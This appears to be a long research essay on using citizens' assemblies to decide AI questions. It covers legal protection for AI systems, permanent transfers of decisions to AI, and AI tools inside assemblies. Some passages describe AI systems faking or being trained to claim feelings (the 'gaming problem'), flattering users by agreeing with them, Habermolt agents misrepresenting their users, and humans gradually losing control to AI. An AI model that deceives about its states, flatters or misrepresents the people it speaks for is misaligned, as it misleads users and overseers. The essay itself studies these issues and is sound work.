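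The government has been polite about the idea. In a debate on 26 February 2026, the junior minister responsible for AI, Niamh Smyth, called an open civic discussion "a really good idea" (Dáil Éireann's *Parliamentary Debates*, 2026). No assembly followed, and the committee asked again in its second report on 9 June. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, mostly cited jobs and young people's worries as reasons in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A week later, deputies questioned the prime minister, Micheál Martin, about his AI strategy, but they talked mainly about redundancies and a social media ban for under-16s, and nobody mentioned the assembly (Dáil Éireann's *Parliamentary Debates*, 16 June 2026).

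Martin preferred a forum on AI at work for government, unions and employers, and announced it in October (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). He planned to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI as well (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact*, 2026). The parliamentary committee was by then finishing a third report, amid claims that some members had tried to weaken it (Brennan, *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'*, 2026). In early November Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly, this time on AI's trade-offs (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026).

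### Legal protection: the question and the witnesses

If Ireland held an assembly on legal protection for AI systems, both houses of parliament would have to pass a resolution to set it up, as Martin explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). Politicians would therefore write the question, although the assembly would then work independently.

The committee's suggested subject, "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology", is too broad. Members would probably spend most of their time on jobs and children's safety, and legal protection for AI systems might get little time. "Should AI systems have rights?" is narrower but combines separate questions, because someone could want to protect a system from suffering without letting it own property or vote. Such rights could also be confused with legal status created for people's convenience. In 2017, for example,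 the European Parliament suggested considering a category of "electronic persons" for some robots to settle who pays when they cause damage, which would not benefit the robots themselves.

A better question would be "Should the law limit how people may treat any AI systems, for the systems' own sake, and if so, which systems and what limits?" Members could answer no to the first part, and then they would not need to answer the rest.

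Witnesses would be harder to choose for an assembly on AI than they were for the one on abortion. The abortion Assembly paired opposing speakers only for the ethics. With AI, experts also disagree about the most important factual question, which is whether software could be conscious. On some theories, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, in which case software could have it. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and that an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran.

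In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their assessment of particular systems is now out of date. They also assumed, as a working hypothesis, that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which a supporter of integrated information theory would reject. An assembly would therefore need opposing witnesses on the science as well as the ethics. It could ask them to write a joint statement of what they agree on, such as how developers train systems to talk about feelings.

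Many of the people who know most about particular AI systems work for the companies that sell them, and they may not attend an assembly. Smyth told parliament that Microsoft and OpenAI had not been able to attend a committee hearing that week and that X had never replied. Google did send someone. A citizens' assembly could expect no better attendance unless parliament gave it the power to summon witnesses.

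Personal testimony, which seems to have carried weight on abortion, would be a problem too. An AI system can write a moving account of its own suffering, but it learned to write from human accounts, and its developer may have trained it to claim feelings or to deny them. It can reproduce the behaviour that people use as evidence of feeling whether or not it feels anything, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the *gaming problem*. Assembly members could still hear from an AI system as a demonstration, as long as they also saw it argue the opposite under different instructions.

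### What the members should decide

Since members can't settle whether a system feels anything, they need a question that they can settle. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that people often lump together as AI governance:

- *Stating values*, including how much risk a society will bear for what it wants. Assemblies suit this well, and their slowness does no harm.
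- *Diagnosing a technical incident*. This needs speed and specialist knowledge, and spreading the details among members could be dangerous. Xiyue would leave it to experts.
- *Responding to an emergency*. An assembly is too slow to choose the response, but it can set limits in advance on what officials may do.
- *Reviewing afterwards* whether institutions acted legitimately.

Birch had proposed something similar for sentience in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Experts would decide whether there is a realistic possibility that an animal or AI system can feel, and a panel of ordinary citizens would decide which precautions are proportionate.

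Values and diagnosis are harder to separate than this suggests. Members can decide whether a 5% chance of suffering justifies a costly law, which is a question of values. But nobody can measure that chance, so experts would have to estimate it by deciding how much weight to give each theory of consciousness. That is partly a philosophical judgement, and panels with different experts could report very different numbers. The division is still useful, because members could say what should happen if experts think suffering is likely, if they think it is possible and if they rule it out, and those answers would still apply if the science changed.

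The ballot could then go through specific measures, as Ireland's abortion ballot went through specific reasons.

| Measure | Main cost to people | Could a later parliament withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must look for signs of distress and publish what they find | Staff time | Easily |
| Nobody may try to make a system suffer for entertainment | Limits what some users can do | Easily |
| Developers must store retired systems instead of deleting them | Storage, and some security risk | Easily |
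| A guardian can go to court on a system's behalf | Lawsuits and delays | Yes, but with cases pending |
| Systems can own property | Competition for wealth | With great difficulty |
| Systems can vote | A share of political power | Perhaps not, since they could vote against it |

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, voluntarily did something like the third in 2025, when it promised to keep the models it releases for as long as the company exists. It also let some models end abusive conversations.

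For each measure, members could choose "never", "only with strong evidence that a system can feel", "if there is a realistic possibility" or "now". The result would depend on how the organisers count the votes. If 99 members split 30, 25, 34 and 10, "a realistic possibility" would win with 34 of the 69 supporters under the Irish rule for time limits, which ignored opponents when choosing between options. But the middle member of the whole assembly, the 50th from the strict end, would want strong evidence first. Organisers should recommend the middle member's choice, because most members would find any stricter option too strict, and most would find any looser option too loose.

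### Legal protection: the vote and the law

Ireland had to hold referendums on marriage and abortion because its constitution prevented parliament from changing the law on either. The constitution doesn't stop parliament from protecting AI systems by ordinary law, as it already protects animals, although owners might challenge such a law in court over their property rights. A constitutional amendment that only allowed such protection would be as abstract as the two that voters rejected in 2024, and cautious voters could reject it just as safely.

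The Irish constitution has a procedure for putting an ordinary bill to a referendum. If a majority of the upper house and at least a third of the lower house ask for it, the president can refuse to sign a bill until the people have voted on it. To block the bill, a majority of voters must reject it, and they must make up at least a third of the electorate. The 73.9% of voters who rejected the care amendment in 2024 made up slightly less than a third of the electorate, so they could not have blocked an ordinary bill. Irish politicians have never used this procedure, and some voters would object to a rule that let a bill become law after such a defeat. But the procedure would let people vote on a finished law instead of a principle.

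Voters might well reject a proposal to protect AI systems. In February 2022, about three quarters of voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt rejected a proposal to give other primates a right to life and to bodily and mental integrity, even though hardly anyone doubts that a chimpanzee can suffer. Ecuadorians approved rights for nature in 2008, but as part of a new constitution. Ireland's assembly on biodiversity recommended in 2023 that the constitution recognise nature as having rights. An assembly may be more willing than an electorate to protect something that can't speak for itself. If so, a referendum on AI could expose a wide gap between them.

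Opponents of legal protection for AI could also act first. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against legal personhood for AI, with no assembly and no public vote. A later legislature can repeal these laws because they are ordinary statutes. Ireland's Eighth Amendment is the example to avoid. It took 35 years to undo, and a constitutional clause declaring that no AI system can ever have legal protection might last as long.

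If voters approved a bill, the hardest part to write would be the clause saying which systems it covers. "Sentient AI" would be even harder to define than "durable relationships" was in the 2024 referendum. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 handles a similar problem for animals with a list that can be extended. It covers all vertebrates, and parliament added octopuses, crabs and their relatives after a team led by Birch had reviewed the evidence. Ministers can add other invertebrates later. A committee reports on whether the government has paid proper attention to animals' welfare, and a minister must reply to parliament within three months. An Irish act could work in the same way, so that voters would at least know who would decide which systems to cover and by what test. An expert body would apply the threshold that the assembly had recommended, and parliament would approve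 each addition to the list.

### A permanent transfer of decisions

Axios reported on 25 November 2026, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta supported keeping humans in charge. Amodei told Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, while Axios stood by its report. Amodei said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern society.

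Amodei's distinction is good, but it leaves out the cases in between. An AI system that decides who gets disability benefits is governing people, even if parliament can revoke its authority. Someone could accept AI decisions on benefits, taxes, even prison sentences, and still answer no to the second test question, which is only about permanent transfers.

Five days after the Axios story, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on this during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026) reports that Ireland's Martin had already endorsed a declaration at the United Nations in September calling for more oversight of advanced AI.

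Despite the word "always," Burnham's proposal is less permanent than the transfer of control it forbids. If people in 2060 decide that humans were wrong to keep control, they will still have the power to change the rule, whereas people who regret a permanent transfer will not be able to undo it.

The Irish procedure could in principle produce such a transfer. Article 6 of Ireland's constitution gives the people the right to decide all questions of national policy "in final appeal". To keep a later referendum from undoing the transfer, an amendment would have to remove both that right and the right to amend the constitution. Irish courts don't treat any article as beyond amendment, so voters could probably do this lawfully. Germany's constitution forbids such a transfer, because Article 79 rules out any amendment that affects the principle that all state authority comes from the people.

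A legal ban of that kind would not stop a transfer that happens in practice. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy and in government, without any system seizing power. A benefits office might keep its legal right to overrule the AI long after the last official who understood the rules had retired. No government would announce this as a permanent transfer, so no referendum would take place.

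An assembly would do more good by asking instead which public decisions a person must always be able to make or reverse, and what the state must keep in working order so that they can. Members could go through decisions one at a time, from parking fines to the use of lethal force, and choose whether AI may only advise, may decide subject to appeal to a human, or may decide under a law that expires. The resulting law could require a public register of the decisions AI makes, and could require offices to run without AI for a few days each year as a drill. If a benefits office could not do its work during the drill, voters would learn that a power they thought they had given AI only temporarily was becoming hard to take back.

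The European Union is a useful comparison. Irish voters agreed in 1972 to join what became the EU, and so gave up the final say on many laws. But members can leave, as Britain did about three and a half years after its referendum. Leaving was slow and expensive, and many people think it was a mistake, but Britain still had courts, ministries and a parliament able to take over the work again.

### Is permanence ever worth it?

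The case for keeping a way out rests on how well later voters would use it. Suppose a transfer has a 90% chance of making a country better off by 1 unit a year, and a 10% chance of making it worse off by 5 units a year, for 50 years. If it is permanent, its average value is

$$50 \times (0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5) = 20.$$

Now suppose that voters review it after five years. If it is going badly, they notice and end it with probability $d$, which avoids 45 years of harm. If it is going well, they end it by mistake with probability $q$, which gives up 45 years of benefit. The average value becomes

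$$20 + 22.5d - 40.5q.$$

With perfect voters, the review more than doubles the value, to 42.5. A review can therefore improve a transfer that is already worth making. It does harm only if voters' chance of scrapping a good system ($q$) is more than about 0.56 times their chance of catching a bad one ($d$).

Supporters of a handover can reasonably say that voters might be that bad at judging the system. A demagogue could turn them against one that worked well, and if they couldn't follow its reasoning, they would struggle to tell a good system from a bad one. Matthew Adelstein, whose argument for handing over most high-stakes decisions assumes AI that reflects on morality better than people do, might put $q$ quite high. But a country that can't tell whether a system is working well also has little basis for the 90%.

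A better argument for permanence is that some bargains need it. Two rival groups might agree to let a neutral AI divide resources between them only if neither could later back out. Even then, a long notice period, or a rule that both sides must agree to end the arrangement, would give them most of the same assurance.

### Why marriage and abortion were easier

Irish adults had been arguing about abortion for over thirty years when the Assembly met, and a majority for change already existed. Opinions about AI are much less settled. In the Swiss survey, 53% said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI, and 27% didn't know who should be mainly responsible for governing it. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues found in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025) that one in five American adults in 2023 thought some AI system was already sentient. In the same survey, 38%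 supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on creating it. Those positions are compatible, but many respondents were probably answering the questions for the first time.

An assembly on AI would therefore help to create public opinion more than reveal it. That strengthens Cristina Lafont's objection to deferring to assemblies, since people outside would have few views of their own to set against the members' conclusions. The debate between the assembly and any vote would also need to be longer than Ireland allowed in 2024. One advantage of unsettled opinion is that people haven't yet spent decades on opposite sides, though this may not last. Sinéad Gibney, an opposition deputy, told parliament that the AI committee was the most divisive of the three she sat on, with government members stressing enterprise and the opposition stressing risk.

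Another difference is how fast the subject changes. Ireland took 25 months to get from the Assembly's first weekend on abortion to a law. Fetal development did not change in that time, but an AI system that members had studied at the first weekend would be obsolete before the law took effect. The Irish AI committee publishes interim reports for this reason. Its chair, Malcolm Byrne, said that events would have moved on if members had waited a few years to report. An assembly can cope with this pace only if it recommends conditions and thresholds and avoids judging particular products.

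The decision would also affect AI systems, which can't vote. Gay people were a minority in Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage, but they could vote, and so could their parents and friends. With AI, nearly every voter stands to gain from cheap AI labour. The usual remedy for an excluded group is to give it the vote, but that would be reckless here, because anyone who could copy a system a million times would control a million votes.

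Representation by a guardian seems safer. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality in 2017, with two people to speak for it, one chosen by the government and one by the river's Māori tribes. An assembly on AI could appoint one advocate to argue that AI systems have interests and another to argue that they don't, without giving either a vote. Future citizens could have an advocate too, which matters most for a permanent transfer, since they would live with it longest.

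Finally, a national decision on abortion mostly takes effect within that country. If Ireland strictly protected AI systems, companies could run them elsewhere, and Irish people could keep using them over the internet. A country can still decide what happens on its own territory, as many do with animal experiments, but voters might fairly ask how much a strict law would protect any AI system.

### A global assembly

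Those cross-border effects are one reason to consider a global assembly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would address how fast to develop the most powerful AI, which is a value question because people have to weigh benefits now against the risk of disaster.

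The essay starts from the events of September 2026, when Amodei called for slower progress and Altman agreed within hours, yet the race went on. Landemore and Tang compare the race to a *stag hunt*, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay together, but each could leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. If even one leaves, the stag escapes. No hunter prefers the hare, and one would take it only for fear that another will leave first.

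Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and holding back while somebody else races is worth nothing. A company should then hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that all the others will. If it has four rivals, each 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is $0.9^4$, or about 66%, so the company races even though everyone would prefer a shared slowdown. Landemore and Tang think the answer is to assure companies that their rivals will hold back, not to force them. Companies and governments need a way to verify what rivals are doing, and a witness that all of them trust. Evaluators can't be that witness if the companies engage them and set the thresholds they judge by.

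Much depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If winning alone were worth 5, a company or government would do best by racing even if it were certain that everyone else would hold back, so assurances wouldn't change its mind. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may see the race that way. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead isn't worth much if the race could ruin everyone, including the leader, but a government that thinks the danger is small won't accept that.

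A global assembly would also have trouble earning the trust that the argument depends on. If its 100 members mirrored the world's population, about 17 would come from China and 4 from the United States. The American government might not listen to it, and nobody could be sure that the Chinese members were free to speak. Independence from governments would make an assembly more credible but leave it without power. Campaigners and researchers showed that a global assembly is possible in 2021, when they brought together 100 people from around the world to deliberate on climate change. They presented the assembly's declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but governments were free to ignore it.

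### Parliaments and courts

Others would leave these questions to the institutions that already make law. Jeremy Waldron's case for parliaments applies well to AI, because members can hold hearings, amend a law line by line and return to it as the technology changes. The Irish AI committee, for example, took evidence for months, heard from young people, and agreed on 85 recommendations despite its divisions. Byrne told parliament that members had changed their views during its work, as supporters of citizens' assemblies hope participants will. But companies lobby parliaments, and governments compete for investment. When Martin answered questions in June, he stressed that Ireland had to be competitive and create jobs. Few voters choose a party for its position on AI minds, so politicians have little to gain from thinking hard about them.

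Courts can protect a group that is too unpopular to win a vote, but they have been reluctant to extend that protection beyond human beings. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, could not use a legal procedure that protects people from unlawful detention. The majority thought giving animals such rights was a matter for legislators. Judges would probably say the same about an AI system, at least at first. They are better placed to enforce a protection that parliament has created than to create one themselves.

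For legal protection, the French route of an assembly followed by parliament seems better than a referendum because parliament, unlike voters, can adjust the list of protected systems every year. For a permanent transfer of power, parliament alone is not enough, since deputies would be giving away a power that voters had only lent them. Such a transfer would need at least a referendum, and even a large majority could not consent for future generations.

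### Deciding for now

A country that isn't sure of its answer can make the decision provisional. Ireland did this to some extent with abortion. The 2018 law required a review within three years, and the reviewer, the barrister Marie O'Shea, recommended making the three-day wait optional. On 16 June 2026, the lower house was due to debate a bill to abolish the wait.

Reviews often happen late. When France passed its bioethics laws in 1994, it promised to re-examine them within five years, but took ten. The next revision took seven years instead of five, and the one after that took ten instead of seven. These delays did limited damage because medicine moved fairly slowly. For AI, a review should probably begin on a fixed date, or earlier if the expert body finds that a new kind of system meets the threshold. Parliament could ask a new group of randomly chosen citizens to do the checking, which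 would be a version of Xiyue's fourth task. Since 2019, the German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council that chooses subjects for assemblies and follows up on their recommendations.

Waiting could do harm if some AI systems can suffer, because companies could create millions of them while a country is still deciding, and build businesses that depend on treating them as they do now. If AI systems can't suffer, early protection could waste money and restrict useful research. A provisional law lets a country try cheaper measures first, such as requiring developers to look for signs of distress, without giving AI systems property rights or the vote.

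Lawmakers also have to choose what happens if everyone forgets about the review. A rule against deleting retired systems should stay in force until parliament repeals it, because nobody can restore a system once its last copy is gone. A law that lets AI make a public decision should lapse on a fixed date unless parliament renews it. Otherwise, AI could keep that power permanently just because nobody acted to end it.

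## What can AI do inside a citizens' assembly?

AI systems already transcribe and translate for some assemblies. Researchers have built other systems that argue with people about their views, draft a group's conclusions or deliberate while their users are away. In most of these jobs the system is an *AI adviser*, which informs, questions or mediates between people who keep the power to decide. Some advisers take over much more of the members' work than others.

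In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Citizens’ Assemblies*, McKinney (2024) sets out eleven possible uses of AI, from the planning of an assembly to its aftermath. McKinney assessed each use by drawing on four interviews and the example of the 2021 global assembly on climate, and concluded that AI could make assemblies more democratic and more capable, as long as organisers proceed cautiously.

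Governments have mostly kept to modest uses of AI. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examines 50 cases from 22 countries, including all kinds of public consultations as well as assemblies. The most common tools sort and summarise what people write, answer questions through a chatbot, or translate. Most of the cases are pilots or one-off projects, and local governments are ahead of national ones.

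### Translating and summarising

The report's chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes several of these cases. At Belgium's 2023 citizens' panel on AI, facilitators recorded the discussions and transcribed them with a speech-to-text program, which saved time and made the record more accurate. During the Conference on the Future of Europe, machine translation let people contribute in any of the European Union's 24 official languages. A global assembly would depend on machine translation, because its members might have no language in common.

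An AI system could read all the public submissions to an assembly, group the arguments and summarise them for members. Members of Ireland's abortion Assembly saw only a sample of the submissions. Officials in Cambridge, England, estimated that such a tool halved the time they needed to analyse residents' comments on a local design code.

But it's hard to tell whether a summary is fair. The philosopher Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, points out that researchers know much better how to judge a translation than a summary of a political debate, which should reflect every opinion. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite a study in which AI summaries gave minority views too little space and changed with the order of the contributions. Organisers can check whether order matters by shuffling the contributions and running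 the program again. The best safeguard for minority views is probably to give the minority its own part of the report, as the French convention did.

### Answering questions and keeping order

Most of the chatbots in the OECD's cases explain how to take part. Madrid's, for example, helps residents navigate the city's participation website. In 2024, the French council that had run the convention on the end of life went further and adopted a tool for searching its proceedings. Anyone can ask it a question in ordinary language and get an answer with references to the videos and written records.

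That tool is for people outside the assembly, and it partly answers Lafont's complaint that they can't follow the members' reasoning. A voter who wants to know why members rejected a safeguard no longer has to watch 27 days of video, but the tool doesn't help voters who have never heard of the convention.

A chatbot could answer the small factual questions that come up during table discussions. Members of the Irish assembly who wanted to know more about fatal fetal abnormalities had to wait for a later weekend. But if a chatbot makes a mistake, only one table may see it, whereas a witness answers in front of everyone, including people who know enough to object.

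AI can also moderate discussions. In 2021, 514 Chileans spent three days discussing pensions and healthcare on a Stanford University video platform, where an automated facilitator called Alice divided up speaking time and encouraged quiet people to talk. Dividing up speaking time is a good job for a machine because anyone can check whether it counted the minutes correctly. It also addresses some Irish members' doubts about whether anyone was dominating the discussions.

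Moderating what people say is riskier. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland describe an experiment in which an AI system suggested more courteous wording to people arguing about politics. The conversations improved, and the participants' views on policy did not shift. But on a deep moral question, the words that offend may be essential to the argument. Someone who says that abortion kills a child is stating the belief their case rests on, and a program that proposed "ends a pregnancy" instead would favor the other side. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to keep debate civil without suppressing real disagreement. For abortion, a human facilitator who knows the dispute still seems better able to tell incivility from real disagreement.

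### Challenging a member's view

Members of an assembly may hear few good arguments against their own views, especially if one side has few members. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype that argues with one person at a time. It is designed for *radical moral disagreements*, such as abortion, in which people's positions are part of their identity, each side distrusts the other's evidence, and there may be no principled middle ground.

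A conversation has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a particular war was justified.
2. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user corrects or confirms.
3. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, with core values, specific claims and points on which this opponent will not give way.
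4. A third agent argues from that profile. It tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which values come first.
5. Other models analyse the transcript and show the user where the two sides agreed, where they didn't, and how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

The third stage is there because chatbots tend to agree with their users. If the system made up its opponent during the conversation, the opponent might drift towards the user's framing.

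CONSIDER doesn't try to move anyone towards the centre. Some earlier chatbots did, and their designers counted less extreme answers afterwards as success. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to a machine that sounds authoritative. They follow John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view is worth hearing even if it is wrong, because people who never have to defend a belief forget why they hold it.

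There is no evidence yet that the tool works, because nobody has tested whether it helps users understand their own position or anyone else's better. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and helped to identify seven risks. Some users might become more fixed in their views or treat the conversation as a contest. Others might come to prefer talking to a patient machine over arguing with a neighbour. The prototype runs on Llama 3, a model from 2024, so a current system would probably argue better.

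An artificial opponent is more useful to an assembly that has too few real ones. In Ireland, so few members opposed constitutional change at the start that many tables must have had no opponents. CONSIDER could have let members hear the missing case before they voted, but they might have heard a language model's idea of an Irish conservative. Organisers could reduce this risk by first asking real opponents of abortion to read the profile and say whether they would endorse it.

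### Drafting a common statement

The best-known experiment on AI in deliberation tested the Habermas Machine, a system Google DeepMind built to write statements that a divided group could endorse. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

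Each member privately writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model turns the paragraphs into candidate statements for the group. A second model predicts, from each member's paragraph, how that member would rank the candidates. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings, which amounts to a simulated election before the group sees any statements. In the experiments, members themselves then ranked several of the statements, and each wrote a criticism of the winner. The machine used the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the members also ranked. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

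The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs. Suppose five people are discussing whether the law should protect AI systems for their own sake. Under statement A, the law would protect them now. Under B, it would not, and under C, it would only require developers to look for signs of distress.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
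| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

C would come last if only first choices counted, but three of the five prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B. Under the Schulze method, a statement that beats each of the others head to head wins, so C wins. The method also prevents several near-identical versions of A from splitting A's support.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to act as mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and the comparison did not include professional facilitators or a face-to-face meeting. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include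 the minority's view.

Criticism improved the drafts. Members preferred the revised statement to the original about two times in three, and a further experiment suggested that they didn't prefer it only because it came later. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, which had a weight of 29% in the first drafts and 36% in the revised ones.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of members on each side, which grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't converge. But there were signs of similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may explain the effect, rather than anything special about AI.

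In April and May 2023 the researchers also ran what they called a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for real assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. (The OECD's chapter gives the assembly's size as 5,734, but that is the total for all the experiments.) They met online for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Opinion moved in the same direction across the groups on five of these. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

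Members heard no experts and spent only an hour on three questions, while Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion. The researchers also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments. None of the nine questions they used was as deep a moral dispute as abortion or assisted dying, and the lack of movement on Brexit suggests that the machine might achieve less on such disputes.

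The machine's writing would probably be better now, because it ran on Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind introduced in 2022, and today's systems are far more capable. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone could build a similar mediator by prompting ordinary chatbots, and that designers could change the voting rule to give the minority more influence. An assembly that used such a tool should therefore choose its own voting rule in advance. The Irish organisers' method of counting votes on time limits shows how much a rule that nobody discussed can affect the outcome.

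### Speaking for people who are absent

The Habermas Machine predicts what members would think of a draft, but members still have to attend and write. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *HABERMOLT*. On their public website, Habermolt, an AI agent deliberates for each user.

The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on what it learns. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user sets and joins those where it judges it knows enough. It writes an opinion in the user's name, sometimes proposes a statement for the whole group, and ranks the statements all the agents have proposed. The Schulze method picks a winner, which can change whenever somebody joins or edits something. Users can correct anything their agent has done, and a weekly email shows them one recent action to review, usually the one that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

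By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means two texts are as similar as possible. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes alone began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

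The agents therefore seem to have filled gaps in their notes with whatever a language model tends to generate about the subject. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more unusual views. A better test would compare what an agent wrote alone with what its own user said when asked.

Users could catch these errors, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but it seems more likely that most never looked, since an agent can join discussions its user doesn't know about. An agent that is wrong about its user also repeats the mistake in every discussion it joins, and correcting its notes later doesn't change what it has already submitted.

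Members sometimes miss assembly meetings, as some did at the first meeting of Ireland's assembly. An AI agent could present a missing member's views to their table, but the member would have formed those views without hearing that weekend's evidence, and assemblies exist to find out what people think after they have heard the evidence.

Using an AI agent to speak for those who can never attend, such as future citizens or AI systems that may have interests, would be harder to justify than using one for a missing member, since nobody could correct the agent. A human advocate who openly argues one side doesn't claim to know what the absent party thinks.

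### Common ground or open disagreement?

A group can usually agree on a statement if it is vague enough. Suppose somebody adds a fourth statement, D, to the example above, which says that the law on AI systems should be humane and follow the evidence. All five members still put their own favourite first, but now put D second. D beats A by three votes to two, B by three to two and C by four to one, so it wins, even though Parliament would learn nothing from it.

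Habermolt's results suggest that this happens in practice. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Two AI models judged the statements on how well they reflected the agents' opinions and how easily an official could act on them, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The site's own method did best at reflecting opinions, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 for how easily an official could act on its statements. They gave 3.9 and 2.9 to a single model that had read all the opinions and been told to be specific.

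Low and colleagues conclude that designers must trade one quality against the other. How much they must give up is unclear, because the two judges disagreed when comparing the specific statement with one that a model had written without that instruction. One judge rated the specific version as the better reflection of the agents' views 26% of the time, and the other did so 87% of the time.

Other critics think agreement is the wrong aim, even if the statement is precise. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not want discussion steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that its designers decided what deliberation is for when they chose what the system should maximise. Tessler and colleagues had replied to part of this in 2024, arguing that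 a group statement can record a range of views and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement".

That reply works for a report but not for a decision. Ireland's Assembly needed to vote on whether to leave abortion law to parliament, not to agree on a paragraph that everyone could live with. A drafting machine could still have been useful earlier, when members spent hours arguing over what to put on the ballot. Its task would have been to give each side an option it recognised as its own, which is nearly the opposite of finding one statement that everybody accepts.

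Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a way to keep the disagreement visible. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had already spoken to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Independently of the interview, about half were chosen to see a display of the interviewees, arranged by how strongly a model predicted each would support the proposal. These viewers had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support, where they could hear the interviewees describe their experiences in their own voices. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

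The display changed how people felt about losing, but not what they thought of the proposals. Among those who hadn't had the interview, it raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though this result is less certain (p = 0.06). People who saw the display also saw others' views as more rational and more worthy of respect, but they were no keener to talk to the people who held them.

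These figures need some caution. The people who didn't see the display got little more than the result, so almost any explanation might have helped. The benefit was also much smaller for people who had been interviewed. The study's figures imply that the display raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and took losing harder. If so, the display might help even less with assembly members who lose, since they spend far more than 45 minutes on the process.

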